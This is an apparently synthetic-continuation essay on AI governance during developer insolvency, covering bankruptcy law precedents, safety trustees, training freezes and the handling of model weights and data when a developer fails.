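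A licence condition holds up better in bankruptcy than a contract because the law treats regulators differently from creditors. Section 362(b)(4) of the US Bankruptcy Code exempts government bodies from the automatic stay when they enforce their "police and regulatory power". A safety agency with authority over training could therefore order a bankrupt developer to stop a run, but it could not use the exemption to collect money.

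Courts check whether an agency is protecting the public or its own finances. When a state is also the developer's backer, a freeze ordered by the department that lent the money looks like debt collection, so a different department should license the developer.

In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a bankrupt estate may not abandon property in breach of a law reasonably designed to protect the public from identified hazards. A bankrupt company had stored oil contaminated with toxic PCBs at sites in New York and New Jersey. The trustee managing its estate wanted to abandon both sites, which had negative value, as bankruptcy law normally allows. After abandoning the New York site, the trustee withdrew the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system.

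An unguarded server holding model weights is a fairly close comparison. But the decision helps only if a law already requires someone to secure the weights. The court also said that a speculative future breach would not be enough, so an agency would need evidence about what the particular model can do.

Canada's Redwater decision in 2019 goes further because it also deals with who is paid first. Redwater, an Alberta oil company, had licences for 84 wells. After it failed, the accountants managing the estate wanted to keep the 17 most productive wells, sell them for the main lender's benefit, and leave the regulator with the rest. Canada's Supreme Court rejected this plan by five votes to two. It held that plugging old wells was a public duty attached to the licences, and that the regulator was not a creditor when it enforced that duty. The estate therefore had to pay for the clean-up before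 it paid the lender.

A similar law for AI could require a developer to secure or delete its weights before creditors received anything. Lenders would object to paying for a risk they did not create, and would charge more or lend less. They would also have a reason to check, before lending, that the developer could afford to close safely.

Section 525 of the US Bankruptcy Code, however, is a serious obstacle to a licence that depends directly on solvency. It forbids government bodies to revoke or suspend a licence solely because its holder is bankrupt, was insolvent or has not paid a debt that bankruptcy could cancel. The Federal Communications Commission cancelled radio licences that a company called NextWave had won with bids of about $4.7 billion, because NextWave had stopped paying for them. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that section 525 prohibited this, even though the commission had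 a regulatory motive.

The condition should therefore depend on whether the developer can operate safely. A regulator could require a funded reserve, a minimum security staff and a tested closure plan, and suspend training if any of these is missing. A bankrupt developer would keep its licence if it met all three requirements, but even a solvent developer would lose its licence if it had fired its security team.

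### Checking, certifying and suing

A trustee needs to learn of a failure before the insolvency filing. In the British example, 124 days passed between the failed test and administration, and the certifier's report took 45 of them. Monthly cash figures delivered within a week would have given the supplier 38 more days.

The chief executive and chief financial officer should both sign each report. Their certificate should state the lowest cash balance of the month, list overdue debts and disclose any failure they expect in the next 90 days. A late or knowingly false certificate should be enough to start the freeze. An outside auditor can confirm the bank balances and the arithmetic every quarter but will rarely vouch for a forecast. The trustee therefore also needs to see the bank accounts directly.

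The agreement should entitle the trustee to copies of the main computing and loan contracts, and to prompt notice when the board hires insolvency advisers, which companies often do weeks or months before filing. The trustee would have to keep the news confidential.

Somebody must also be able to sue to enforce the trigger, so the trustee should be a party to the agreement that contains it, as with the backer's deed. The trustee can then ask a court to stop a training run, and nobody can change the terms without its consent. It also needs its own money for lawyers, because a developer can outspend it and delay the case until the filing date.

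The backer is poorly placed to enforce the trigger. Suppose it owns 20% of a developer worth $50 billion, and investors would cut that value by a tenth if training stopped. Enforcing the trigger would cost the backer $1 billion, while most of the benefit would go to others, so it would nearly always grant a waiver. A drafter can let backers waive their own financial rights but allow only the trustee to waive the freeze, for a maximum of perhaps 30 days and with a copy of the waiver sent to the regulator.

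The parties should agree all this while the developer is healthy. *Directive (EU) 2026/799* (2026), which EU member states must now write into national law, gives an example of a change that courts may be able to undo after an insolvency: adding an unusual termination right to an existing contract. It also requires directors to file within three months of when they knew, or should have known, that the company was insolvent, so a trustee who waits for proof of legal insolvency may have very little time left before the filing.

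### Weights and data during bankruptcy

Hardly any case law covers what happens to a bankrupt developer's models. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) reported in June that virtually no bankruptcy had tested the treatment of AI assets. Character.AI's sale was still awaiting court approval in early December. Under the general American rule, almost everything the company owns, including weights, becomes part of its estate. Whoever manages the estate has to get money for creditors, and can keep selling access to existing models, sell the weights with the court's approval, and abandon property that costs more than it is worth.

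A freeze on new training runs only occasionally conflicts with the job of recovering money for creditors, because a bankrupt developer can rarely afford a large run. The exception is a run that is nearly complete, since the finished model might sell for much more than the unfinished one. A freeze on releases is harder to maintain because a new product could bring in cash immediately. Deleting the weights is hardest, because a court would probably not allow it unless a law required it.

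A sale can also release the models from the developer's promises. American courts can approve a sale "free and clear" of other people's claims, and a buyer may argue that this frees it from the old developer's agreement to pause. Rules that apply to whoever runs the model are safer. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* explains that, for copyright, a sale order may protect the buyer from claims about the seller's past conduct, but not from liability for what the buyer does next.

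A more ambitious design would keep the weights out of the estate. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues point out in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* that bankruptcy does not enlarge a company's property rights, so if a company has only limited permission to use somebody else's model, its estate gets the same limited permission. A developer could deliberately put itself in this position by having an independent trust own the weights and license them back for approved uses.

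American law might then help the trust. Courts have held that a company generally can't transfer a non-exclusive patent or copyright licence without the owner's consent, even in bankruptcy, and section 365(e)(2) exempts some non-transferable contracts from the ban on ipso facto clauses. The appeals court for Delaware, where both Builder.ai and Character.AI filed, follows a strict test under which, Morgan Lewis explains, a bankrupt company may be unable even to keep such a licence if the owner objects. The trust could stop new training, but it could also cut off every customer, so it should promise in advance to let existing services continue during a wind-down.

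This design is expensive and untested. Lenders would lose their best security, and investors would own a company without its main asset. It is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. If they are only trade secrets, the rule against transferring licences may not apply. If a developer moved its weights into a trust when it was already short of money, creditors might also try to have the transfer reversed.

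Personal data has a little more protection. If a sale would break the developer's privacy policy, the court may appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman to report on the sale. The ombudsman has no veto, as Spencer Fane notes, but the judge must consider the report. Congress could create a similar role for an expert who examines whether the proposed buyer can protect the model weights. Until then, the safety trustee could ask the court to hear it, and should have the technical evidence ready before the first hearing.

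Privacy law does not cover everything sensitive in a developer's files. According to Spencer Fane, buyers now look for failed companies' internal messages and code histories because these make good training data. At an AI developer, these records might also describe ways around a model's safeguards or weaknesses in its security. The closure plan should identify any that do, so that nobody sells them in bulk with ordinary office messages.

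European law may soon make it easier to transfer a whole AI business. Under the 2026 directive, the buyer in a pre-pack, a sale arranged before formal insolvency, takes over the contracts the business needs without the other party's consent. The rule does not apply if the buyer competes with that party. A little-known buyer could therefore acquire a developer's models and the computing capacity to train them further, although the supplier of that capacity would keep any termination rights in the contract.

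But the directive lets each country require the person supervising the sale to consider the public interest as well as the price. A government could require in its national version that the weights go only to a buyer who can protect them.
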